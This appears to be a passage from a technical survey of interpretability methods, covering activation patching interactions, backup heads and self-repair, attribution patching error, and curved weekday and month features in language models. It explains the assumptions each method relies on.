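Noising gives both backups an effect of zero, so a researcher who only removed heads one at a time would discard the whole mechanism. Denoising similarly misses a component that works only when another is restored with it, as in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, where restoring the head alone did nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the backup result for an idealised model. If each of several components carries enough of the difference between two prompts to flip a decision, patching any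 one of them flips it, but no single ablation does.

With two heads, comparing the effects of noising and denoising is enough to identify how the heads interact. A head in a real model can be a backup for one component and depend on another. These two interactions can cancel, so the head's noising and denoising effects can agree even though it interacts with both components.

### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

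Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the difference between the two directions from four runs. They divide what reaches the later layers into the output of the component under study and everything that bypasses it. The bypass consists of the output of the other heads in the same layer and the state that the residual connection carries past the component. In the notation below, 1 stands for clean and 0 for corrupted.

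| Rest of the model | Component | Run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Ordinary clean run | Y₁₁ |
| Clean | Corrupted | Noising | Y₁₀ |
| Corrupted | Clean | Denoising | Y₀₁ |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Ordinary corrupted run | Y₀₀ |

The later layers recompute in every run. The two effects are

Noising = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

Denoising = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

and their difference is the interaction effect:

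Interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

So noising = denoising + interaction. This identity holds for any model and any pair of prompts. For head A in the backup example, the four scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives 0 = 1 + (−1). In the joint-need example, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 1 = 0 + 1. A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a positive one means it matters more.

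Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" and describe noising as containing the interaction. That description depends on which prompt is labeled clean. Swapping the labels turns every noising run into a denoising run, so the effect that contained the interaction becomes the pure one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also note that the causal-inference literature uses these terms inconsistently, since their term for the noising effect originally referred to what they call the pure effect. A safer description is that the two directions measure a component's effect against different backgrounds, and that neither measures its effect in general.

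### When the interaction disappears

Let Ψ be the function by which the later layers turn the residual stream into a score. Let z be the state in the corrupted run just after the component has written to it, m the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and r the change in everything that bypasses it. The states in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram, and

Interaction = Ψ(z + m + r) − Ψ(z + r) − Ψ(z + m) + Ψ(z)

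If Ψ is smooth, the interaction can't exceed a limit set by three quantities:

|Interaction| ≤ ‖m‖ · ‖r‖ · K

K is the largest curvature of Ψ anywhere on the parallelogram, where curvature means how fast the slope changes. The interaction is therefore small if the component barely changes between the prompts, if the rest barely changes, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. This curvature is in the later layers' response and doesn't depend on whether the states themselves lie on a curved surface.

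For example, suppose a state (x, y) starts at (0, 0), the component adds (2, 0), and the rest adds (0, 3). If the score is the product xy, it is 6 with both changes and 0 with only one or neither, so the interaction is 6. K is 1 for this function, so the interaction equals the limit of 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

The interaction is zero at any distance if the later layers are affine, but it can also be zero when they aren't. If the score is x² + y², the four values are 13, 9, 4 and 0, and the interaction is 13 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 0. The function is curved, but the component changes only x, the rest changes only y, and no term contains both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the interaction is zero whenever the score is the sum of one part that depends only on the component's change and another that depends only on the rest. The limit in this example is 12, so a large limit doesn't imply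 a large interaction. Positive and negative curvature can also cancel across the parallelogram.

Some artificial transformers meet this condition by design. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. It stores each variable in its own subspace, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. Researchers use such programs to test methods for finding circuits, so a method can score well on them and still fail on a language model because of interactions.

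### How much the two directions disagree

To see how much this matters in trained models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average noising effect and again by its average denoising effect. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The figures for GPT-2 small are:

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank agreement |
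|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One noun changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| "John and Mary" sentences | The names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The gendered wording changes | 0.603 |
| Later year ("from the year 1741 to the year 17") | The starting year now ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| "John and Mary" sentences | New names, with none repeated | 0.509 |

On the sentences with new names, agreement fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the year task it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

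The "John and Mary" task appears twice with very different results, although the model is the same, so additivity is not a fixed property of a model. When the two prompts are similar, the component and its surroundings differ only a little between them, which keeps the interaction small. In a test on six heads, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the experimenters moved a head's patched output from its clean value toward its corrupted one.

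Using the most similar prompts can hide part of the mechanism. When two names swap roles, the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same in both runs. With swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, would be among the top 26 heads when ranked by the effect of noising. With three new names, one of these heads ranks second.

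### The heads of the "John and Mary" circuit

Earlier work assigned 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to this circuit. Some of these heads detect a repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 then steer the name movers away from it. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts with new names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

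| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Repetition (induction) | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. L9H6 falls from second to 142nd, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this head, which copies the right name, is one of the three most harmful in the model. L8H6 rises from 133rd to first.

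The repetition and S-inhibition heads score near zero in denoising because their signal is useless in a prompt with no repeated name. The names in the corrupted prompt are also all new, so a signal about which one to avoid can't help a name mover produce "Mary". Patching in a name mover's clean output avoids this problem because that output already contains the right name.

These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than its own average size.

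The effects of separate knockouts can be a poor predictor of their joint effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with values from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. In 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing every head lowered the logit difference less than replacing only the circuit heads, which supposedly perform the task.

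The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Removing only these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1. If the two groups' effects were additive, removing both would instead produce a total drop of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19.

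The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness is to remove everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This is a joint patch, so it includes all the interactions among the removed heads. The joint effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus a correction for every group of two or more. A circuit of 26 heads contains about 67 million such groups, including 325 pairs, which is too many to measure them all.

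### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against eliminating the interaction. Ranking heads by denoising removes it, but also pushes eight of the nine repetition heads out of the top 26, and the name movers depend on these heads to choose the right name. They would rather measure the interaction and use it to learn what a head does.

In their data, the name movers, whose work other heads can partly replace, typically have a large denoising effect and a negative interaction. Heads that matter only in combination have almost no denoising effect and a positive interaction. The negative name movers typically have a negative denoising effect and a positive interaction. A large interaction is also a warning that the finding depends on the choice of prompts.

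They compare this to a medical study of alcohol and infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. Alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and protect against it in older people. The important finding is that the effect depends on age, so a single average would describe neither group.

This is a good reason to measure all four runs, even though patching every component in both directions takes about twice as many runs as patching in one. But the sign of an interaction alone doesn't identify a head's role. The repetition heads and the negative name movers both interact positively with the rest of the model, yet they relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Removing an S-inhibition head makes the repetition heads matter less, as expected if the heads act in sequence. Removing the S-inhibition head L8H6 also halves the harm done by each negative name mover, so these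 heads do more harm when the S-inhibition signal is present.

The interpretation also relied on a circuit whose groups other researchers had already established by removing combinations of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that in a model without such clear groups, a head's interaction would be a mixture that is hard to interpret. They hope the interaction can narrow a search through combinations, but don't claim that it replaces the search.

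A second task shows backup among feedforward blocks. When GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than the one given, removing the block in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate drops. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also found non-negligible interactions between components in different layers of a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters.

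### Normalisation and self-repair

The final normalisation stops the effects of separate patches from adding up, even if no component's output depends on another's. Suppose the state has two numbers, normalisation divides the state by its length, and the score is the first number of the result. The embedding contributes (0, 4) and two heads each contribute (3, 0).

With both heads, the state is (6, 4), its length is 7.21 and the score is 0.83. With one head removed, the state is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the score is 0.60. With neither head, the score is 0. Removing either head alone lowers the score by 0.23, but removing both lowers it by 0.83. When one head is removed, the other writes the same output as before, but that output contributes more to the score because the state is shorter and the model divides by a smaller number.

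Self-repair is when a model compensates for a removed component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda isolated the part due to normalisation by removing a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The attention heads and feedforward block in each layer of this model work in parallel, so no other head or feedforward block receives this head's output. Removing the head still did less damage than its direct contribution implied, and only the final normalisation could have made up the difference. They concentrated on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, so their results describe the cases where there was most to repair.

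Other components can also change what they write when some are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads that earlier work had identified rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To check that the backups made up for some of the loss, the paper also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs. The logit difference fell by another 0.57.

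Normalisation doesn't explain this case. When the experimenters kept the scale factors from the intact run, the backups retained about 80% of their increase in importance.

A dormant backup can be impossible to find by examining components one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a backup and an irrelevant component can get the same value on any score based on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The paper's method therefore removes a known group first, then measures how much more each remaining component matters. Given a random backup and a random other head, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The researcher still has to know which group to remove. In tests on other mechanisms, the method's scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank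 correlation was only 0.12.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the label "backup" doesn't fit all eight heads equally well. Four of them copy names as the name movers do, but removing the name movers barely changed the effect of three of these four. The largest changes they report were in two heads that normally hurt the answer. Once the name movers were gone, removing L11H2 lowered the logit difference by 0.24 instead of raising it by 0.36, and removing L10H7 lowered it by 0.27 instead of raising it by 1.25. So some of the self-repair consists of harmful heads ceasing to do harm. The two papers needn't contradict each other, because the eight backups can respond strongly as a group even if some of them don't individually. Their methods also differ, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets a head's contribution to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace it with its value from another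 prompt.

### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately requires one run per component. That is manageable for 144 heads, but a single feedforward block in Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which records how fast the score changes as each activation changes. The estimate for a component is

estimated effect = g · m

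where g is the gradient at the component in the run that would receive the patch, and m is now the change that the patch would make. One backward pass through the network gives g for every component. The estimate is exact if the score changes in a straight line from the old value to the new one.

This assumption can fail when additivity holds, and vice versa, as the two score functions from the earlier example show. In the table, we start from the clean state (2, 3) and set either x or both numbers to zero.

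| Score | Removing x | Attribution estimate for x | Removing both | Sum of the two single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | −6 | −6 | −6 | −12 |
| x² + y² | −4 | −8 | −13 | −13 |

The attribution estimate for x is exact when the function is xy, even though the effects of patching x and y separately don't add up. The effects do add up for x² + y², but the estimate is twice as large as it should be. Attribution estimates always add up because they all come from the same linear approximation, so this is no evidence that the actual effects are additive.

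Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching in 14 combinations of model and task. In 13 of them, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 15% and 69% of the range of true effects.

They traced most of it to curvature in the network after the component. For a neuron, one might expect the neuron's own activation function to be responsible, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Their correction adds the second-order term

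½ mᵀHm

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. For x² + y², this adds 4 to the estimate of −8 and gives the right answer, −4. A more careful version divides the patch into several small steps and corrects each one. The table gives the error before and after a five-step correction.

| Model | Name task, before | Name task, after | Factual task, before | Factual task, after |
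|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 18% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 3% | 42% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 4% | 53% | 49% |

The correction works well on the name task in three of the four models but leaves most of the error uncorrected on factual questions. Some of this gap may arise because the factual prompts differed by a random token and the name prompts by a natural swap. In Pythia-410M, correcting the name task in a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation.

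Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. On the name task, GPT-2's head L4H11 has the seventh largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The correction moves it to 12th.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposes estimating the errors from a small number of exact patches. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. The method therefore patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates for all the components it hasn't measured. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, it adds 0.02. The average would be 0.096, mostly because of one unusual component. The method uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

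With 256 exact patches per layer, this correction reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with a method that spends the same computing time only on checking the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. When the experimenters took the median from components chosen for their large estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons on Gemma, so the correction adds little for someone who only wants those.

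A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues corrected each head's average effect on new prompts using exact patches from earlier prompts only. This reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79% on factual questions in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the increase to selection bias, because they had run exact patches on each head for the prompts where its estimated effect was large.

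Both corrections are meant to estimate the effect of patching a single component. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects don't imply that a circuit is faithful under an intervention on all its parts together. In the backup example, a perfect correction of the noising estimates would give each head an effect of 0, but removing both heads would still have an effect of 1. Zhang and Wang note that a joint patch adds a second-order term for every pair of components, or 10,296 pairs for GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

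## What each method does when a feature is curved

The shape of a feature can make a partial patch misleading, as with the ring of months, and so can interactions between components. A similar example with weekdays is enough to compare all the methods.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose a model stores the day of the week in two numbers, with the seven days evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.623, 0.782), Wednesday at (−0.223, 0.975) and Thursday at (−0.901, 0.434). The other three days continue round the lower half. Also suppose the unembedding has one direction for each day, pointing from the centre to that day's point. A day's score is the dot product of the state with that day's direction, so the day closest in angle to the state always ranks first.

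The table shows patches that copy states from a run on a Monday prompt into a run on a Wednesday prompt. Its last two rows show an average and a straight-line edit.

| Operation | Result | Distance from centre | Top-scoring day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state | (1, 0) | 1 | Monday |
| Copy the first number | (1, 0.975) | 1.40 | Tuesday |
| Copy the second number | (−0.223, 0) | 0.22 | Thursday and Friday, tied |
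| Average all seven days | (0, 0) | 0 | All seven, tied |
| Go halfway from Monday to Thursday in a straight line | (0.050, 0.217) | 0.22 | Tuesday and Wednesday, tied |

Patching the whole state gives Monday, as it would for a feature of any shape. Copying only the first number gives Tuesday, which appears in neither prompt.

The usual measure, the logit difference, would hide this. Monday's score minus Wednesday's is +1.22 in the Monday run and −1.22 in the Wednesday run. Copying the first number into the Wednesday run raises the difference to +0.27, a normalised effect of 0.61. A researcher could report that the first number carries 61% of the difference between Monday and Wednesday, although the model would now answer "Tuesday". The researcher would see the problem by also checking the full list of answers.

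If one attention head writes the first number and another writes the second, component patches give the same results. The two patches' effects on the logit difference add up, since the second number accounts for the other 0.39, but their effects on the angle do not. The first patch turns the state by −59 degrees and the second by +77, which sum to +18, but patching both turns it by −103.

A subspace patch over both numbers gives Monday again. A flat subspace can therefore hold a curved feature, provided it has enough dimensions.

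A probe with one direction has more trouble. Along the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.623, so the probe doesn't separate them. Tilting the axis a little gives all seven days different scores, but in an order such as Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, so distance along the direction doesn't measure position in the week. Using seven directions, one per day, solves the problem, and a probe for "Monday or not" needs only one direction and a threshold.

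The logit lens already has a direction for each day, so it identifies every day correctly if the layers share coordinates. If the later layers rotate the circle by a seventh of a turn, the lens is always off by one day. The tuned and Jacobian lenses can correct this error.

### Evidence for circles and curves

Real models contain such circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and plotted the part of the state that each group reconstructs. They found circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles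 ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility. Few of the other groups were interpretable, and the researchers could not say whether such features are rare or their search had missed them.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, despite having both circles, so a circle in the states doesn't mean that the model can calculate with it.

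For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues located the circle within the five directions in which states varied most. They replaced the state's position on the circle with that of a new day and set the rest of the state to its average over the task's prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer, and it usually worked better than copying all five directions from another run. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. The point (1, 0.975) would therefore probably count as Tuesday in a real model too.

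*The Shape of Beliefs* studies a quantity that varies continuously, the mean of a normal distribution. It gives Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly match that distribution. As the mean goes from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's states trace a smooth curve.

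Probes could identify which of nine means the numbers came from, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve. The direction that separates the means changes along the curve, so a high probe score in one place is little evidence of which direction works elsewhere.

The curve also affects interventions. Moving a state straight from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 could bring the predicted mean to 500, but the predictions spread much too widely. Following the curve kept the spread closer to 100. A similar path built from the probes' directions kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500. *The Shape of Beliefs* also reports that the states for different means and spreads form a sheet that can't be reconstructed by adding a curve for the mean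 to one for the spread. So for this feature, additivity fails in the representation itself, before any component is patched.

### Moving along the curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Each path runs from one average state at layer 28 to another in 50 steps, and the paper measures how far the resulting outputs are from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs.

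| Task | Straight path | Path along the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any one day. Similarly, in the example above, every day scores between −0.22 and 0.20 halfway from Monday to Thursday, so none stands out.

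Part of the curve's advantage is built into the comparison. A curve fitted through the averages for all seven days has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on its way from Monday to Thursday, so the outputs there should look natural. The paper's reverse test is less open to this objection because it searched for states that would make the outputs follow their ordinary curve, without requiring the states to follow the activation curve. These paths fitted the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² (1 is a perfect fit) of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. However, the search was limited to 32 directions taken from the space used to fit the curve.

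Neither test establishes what the stretches between two days mean.

### A ring or seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested those stretches directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They fitted the same kind of curve and moved the state along it at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, equal steps changed the later state and the output very little near each day and much more between days. At layer 28 the response was much smoother, which suggests that the smooth transitions in the earlier work came partly from steering close to the output.

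Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at each point affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around ordinary states and high sensitivity between them, so they take the pattern as a sign of seven discrete states, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how reliable that sign is. Some of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday words themselves, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those words.

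If the gaps between days on the ring meant something, some text should put the model's states in them. Time of day was a good candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moves the state for a day slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moves it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts with clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving a state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

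Sentences that were uncertain about the day didn't produce states in the gaps between spokes either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the states stayed close to one day's spoke. When the sentence favoured both days equally, the states moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre.

In ordinary web text, the states for a single weekday were widely scattered, typically 0.65 ring radii from their average. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Subtracting that common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 ring radii, and seven clusters appeared.

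Such shifts can spoil even a patch that copies the whole plane. Suppose the ring in the Monday prompt is shifted by (0, 0.65). Monday is then at (1, 0.65), an angle of 33 degrees. In a prompt whose ring hasn't shifted, that angle is closer to Tuesday's (51 degrees) than to Monday's (0 degrees). Using prompts that differ only in the day avoids the problem. So does adding the difference between the averages for two days, which is how Gupta and colleagues steered.

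Their results are persuasive for weekdays, but weekdays are discrete. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work, and the findings on number sequences suggest that some curves are meaningful along their whole length.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with a circle

An SAE can describe the seven days in several ways. Its strengths can't go below zero, so two directions starting at the centre of the circle reach only the wedge between them, and it needs at least three to cover the whole circle. With three directions a third of a turn apart, Tuesday is 1.07 times the first plus 0.90 times the second, so no single direction stands for Tuesday. With seven directions, one per day, Tuesday is 1 times its own direction. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven directions over three, even though the circle is two-dimensional, as Engels and colleagues predicted.

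*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three outcomes. An SAE captures a curve if the same small group of directions reconstructs every point on it. It shatters the curve if separate directions each cover a different stretch. Dilution occurs when many overlapping directions cover the curve and no small group can reconstruct all of it.

The paper first tested SAEs on artificial data made by mixing known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, four at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they used about four directions per input, and did worse with fewer or more. Capturing curves therefore depends on choosing the right sparsity, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

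The second test trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. All the SAEs analysed explained more than 85% of the variation in the states, but they needed many more directions to reconstruct a curve than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which places them in the dilution regime. For calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. For weekdays, individual directions responded to individual days. A good reconstruction therefore preserves the curve but doesn't make it visible in any one direction.

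Whether splitting a curved feature into separate directions is a failure depends on the concept. If Gupta and colleagues are right, a separate direction for each weekday is a fair description of how the model stores weekdays, though it omits their order. Splitting a continuous range such as temperature or colour loses more.

Researchers can try to regroup the pieces afterwards, but the two papers report success with different methods. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping similar directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, that approach failed to group the main directions for days, colours and temperature, while statistics on which directions are active together succeeded. The difference may be partly due to how similarity is used. In the seven-day example, Monday's and Thursday's directions are almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.90, so a direct comparison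 would separate them. But neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so a method that links neighbours in a chain can still collect all seven. The newer paper calls regrouping a workaround because many directions respond to more than one thing.

### Autoencoders with quadratic features

Another option is to change the kind of feature the autoencoder looks for. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace the single dot product with a product of two:

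f(h) = (l·h)(r·h)

where l and r are learned directions. Sums of such features are quadratic functions of the state, and quadratic equations describe circles, cones and similar surfaces. With l and r both equal to (1, 0), the feature is x². A second one gives y², and their sum is 1 for every weekday, 0 at the centre and 1.95 at the patched state (1, 0.975). No single dot product can separate the ring from both its centre and its surroundings in this way.

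Dooms and Gauderis train the autoencoder to reconstruct the products of all pairs of numbers in the state instead of the state itself. They can then find the subspace for a group of features from the learned weights alone, without running any text. In one such subspace, the first digits of years formed a circle, and in another, senses of "new" formed a triangle. Others looked linear, including one for negated verbs. These plots show structure in the states, but they don't show that the model uses it.

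Quadratic features cannot distinguish a state from its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. On a ring of twelve months centred on the origin, January and July would get identical values. This doesn't happen with the seven weekdays, because no two of them are exactly opposite. A bilinear autoencoder therefore assumes less about straightness than an SAE does, but it still assumes a particular family of shapes.

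### The reply from the linear side

Defenders of linear features can accept most of this evidence. Engels and colleagues say their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their hypothesis still describes a state as a sum of features, but some features occupy a plane instead of a line. Their patching results support this version, since replacing the circle's small subspace had almost as much effect as replacing the whole layer.

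Even single directions may be enough for weekdays. Seven on-or-off features whose vectors are arranged around a circle count as linear storage in the sense of Garg and colleagues, because the state is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors. A linear feature should also look like a spoke, with a fixed direction and a strength given by the distance along it. The states that moved inwards as a sentence became less certain fit this description well.

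Reading the days takes slightly more than a dot product. The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, but it is 0.623 for Tuesday instead of the ideal 0. One neuron can correct this by computing ReLU(5x − 4), where x is the dot product. Its output is 1 on Monday and 0 on the other six days.

The arrangement works only if one day is active at a time. Monday plus Wednesday is (0.777, 0.975), which points in exactly the same direction as Tuesday. In the uncertainty experiment, the states for two equally likely days stayed near one spoke or the other instead of clustering between them, which is expected if the model avoids such sums.

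One argument for treating continuous features as linear is that a straight line stays close to the curve over short distances. A line between neighbouring days passes at most 0.10 inside the circle, rising to 0.38 for days two apart and 0.78 for days three apart. A local direction may be good enough for a small edit or for telling two nearby values apart, as the probes in *The Shape of Beliefs* were. The same paper's steering results are evidence against using one direction over the whole range.

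The evidence therefore counts against the claim that every feature has one direction with a meaningful distance along it, but much less against the claim that features lie in small flat subspaces. Gupta and colleagues also cite other work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use that circle for the calculation.

### Which assumptions each method needs

Every method in the table returns a result whether or not its assumptions hold. "To run" means that the method relies on the assumption to produce that result. "To conclude" means that only the stated conclusion depends on the assumption. The table covers patches that insert a state at the layer it came from.

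| Method | Layers share coordinates | Altered states stay on-distribution | Separate effects add | Features are straight directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | To run | To run, because the final steps receive a middle-layer state | To conclude how much each component contributed | To run, with one direction per token |
| Tuned lens | No, a trained map translates | To conclude anything about text unlike the training text | To conclude how much each component contributed | To run, after the map |
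| Jacobian lens | No, an average first-order effect translates | To conclude anything about text unlike the sample | To run, as a first-order approximation | To run, after the map |
| Whole-state patch | No | To conclude that the model normally works this way | To conclude what several patches would do together | To conclude that the state contains "the Monday direction" |
| Component patch | No | To conclude that the component normally has this role | To conclude that the top-ranked components form the circuit | To conclude that the component writes one fixed direction |
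| Subspace patch | No | To conclude that the model normally uses this subspace | To conclude what patching several subspaces would do | To run, though a flat subspace with enough dimensions can hold a curve |
| Probe | To conclude that it works at other layers | To conclude anything from steering along its direction | No | To run, with one direction per class |
| SAE | To conclude that its features mean the same at other layers | To conclude anything from editing a feature | To run, for parts of the state; to conclude, for effects on the output | To run, with one direction per feature |
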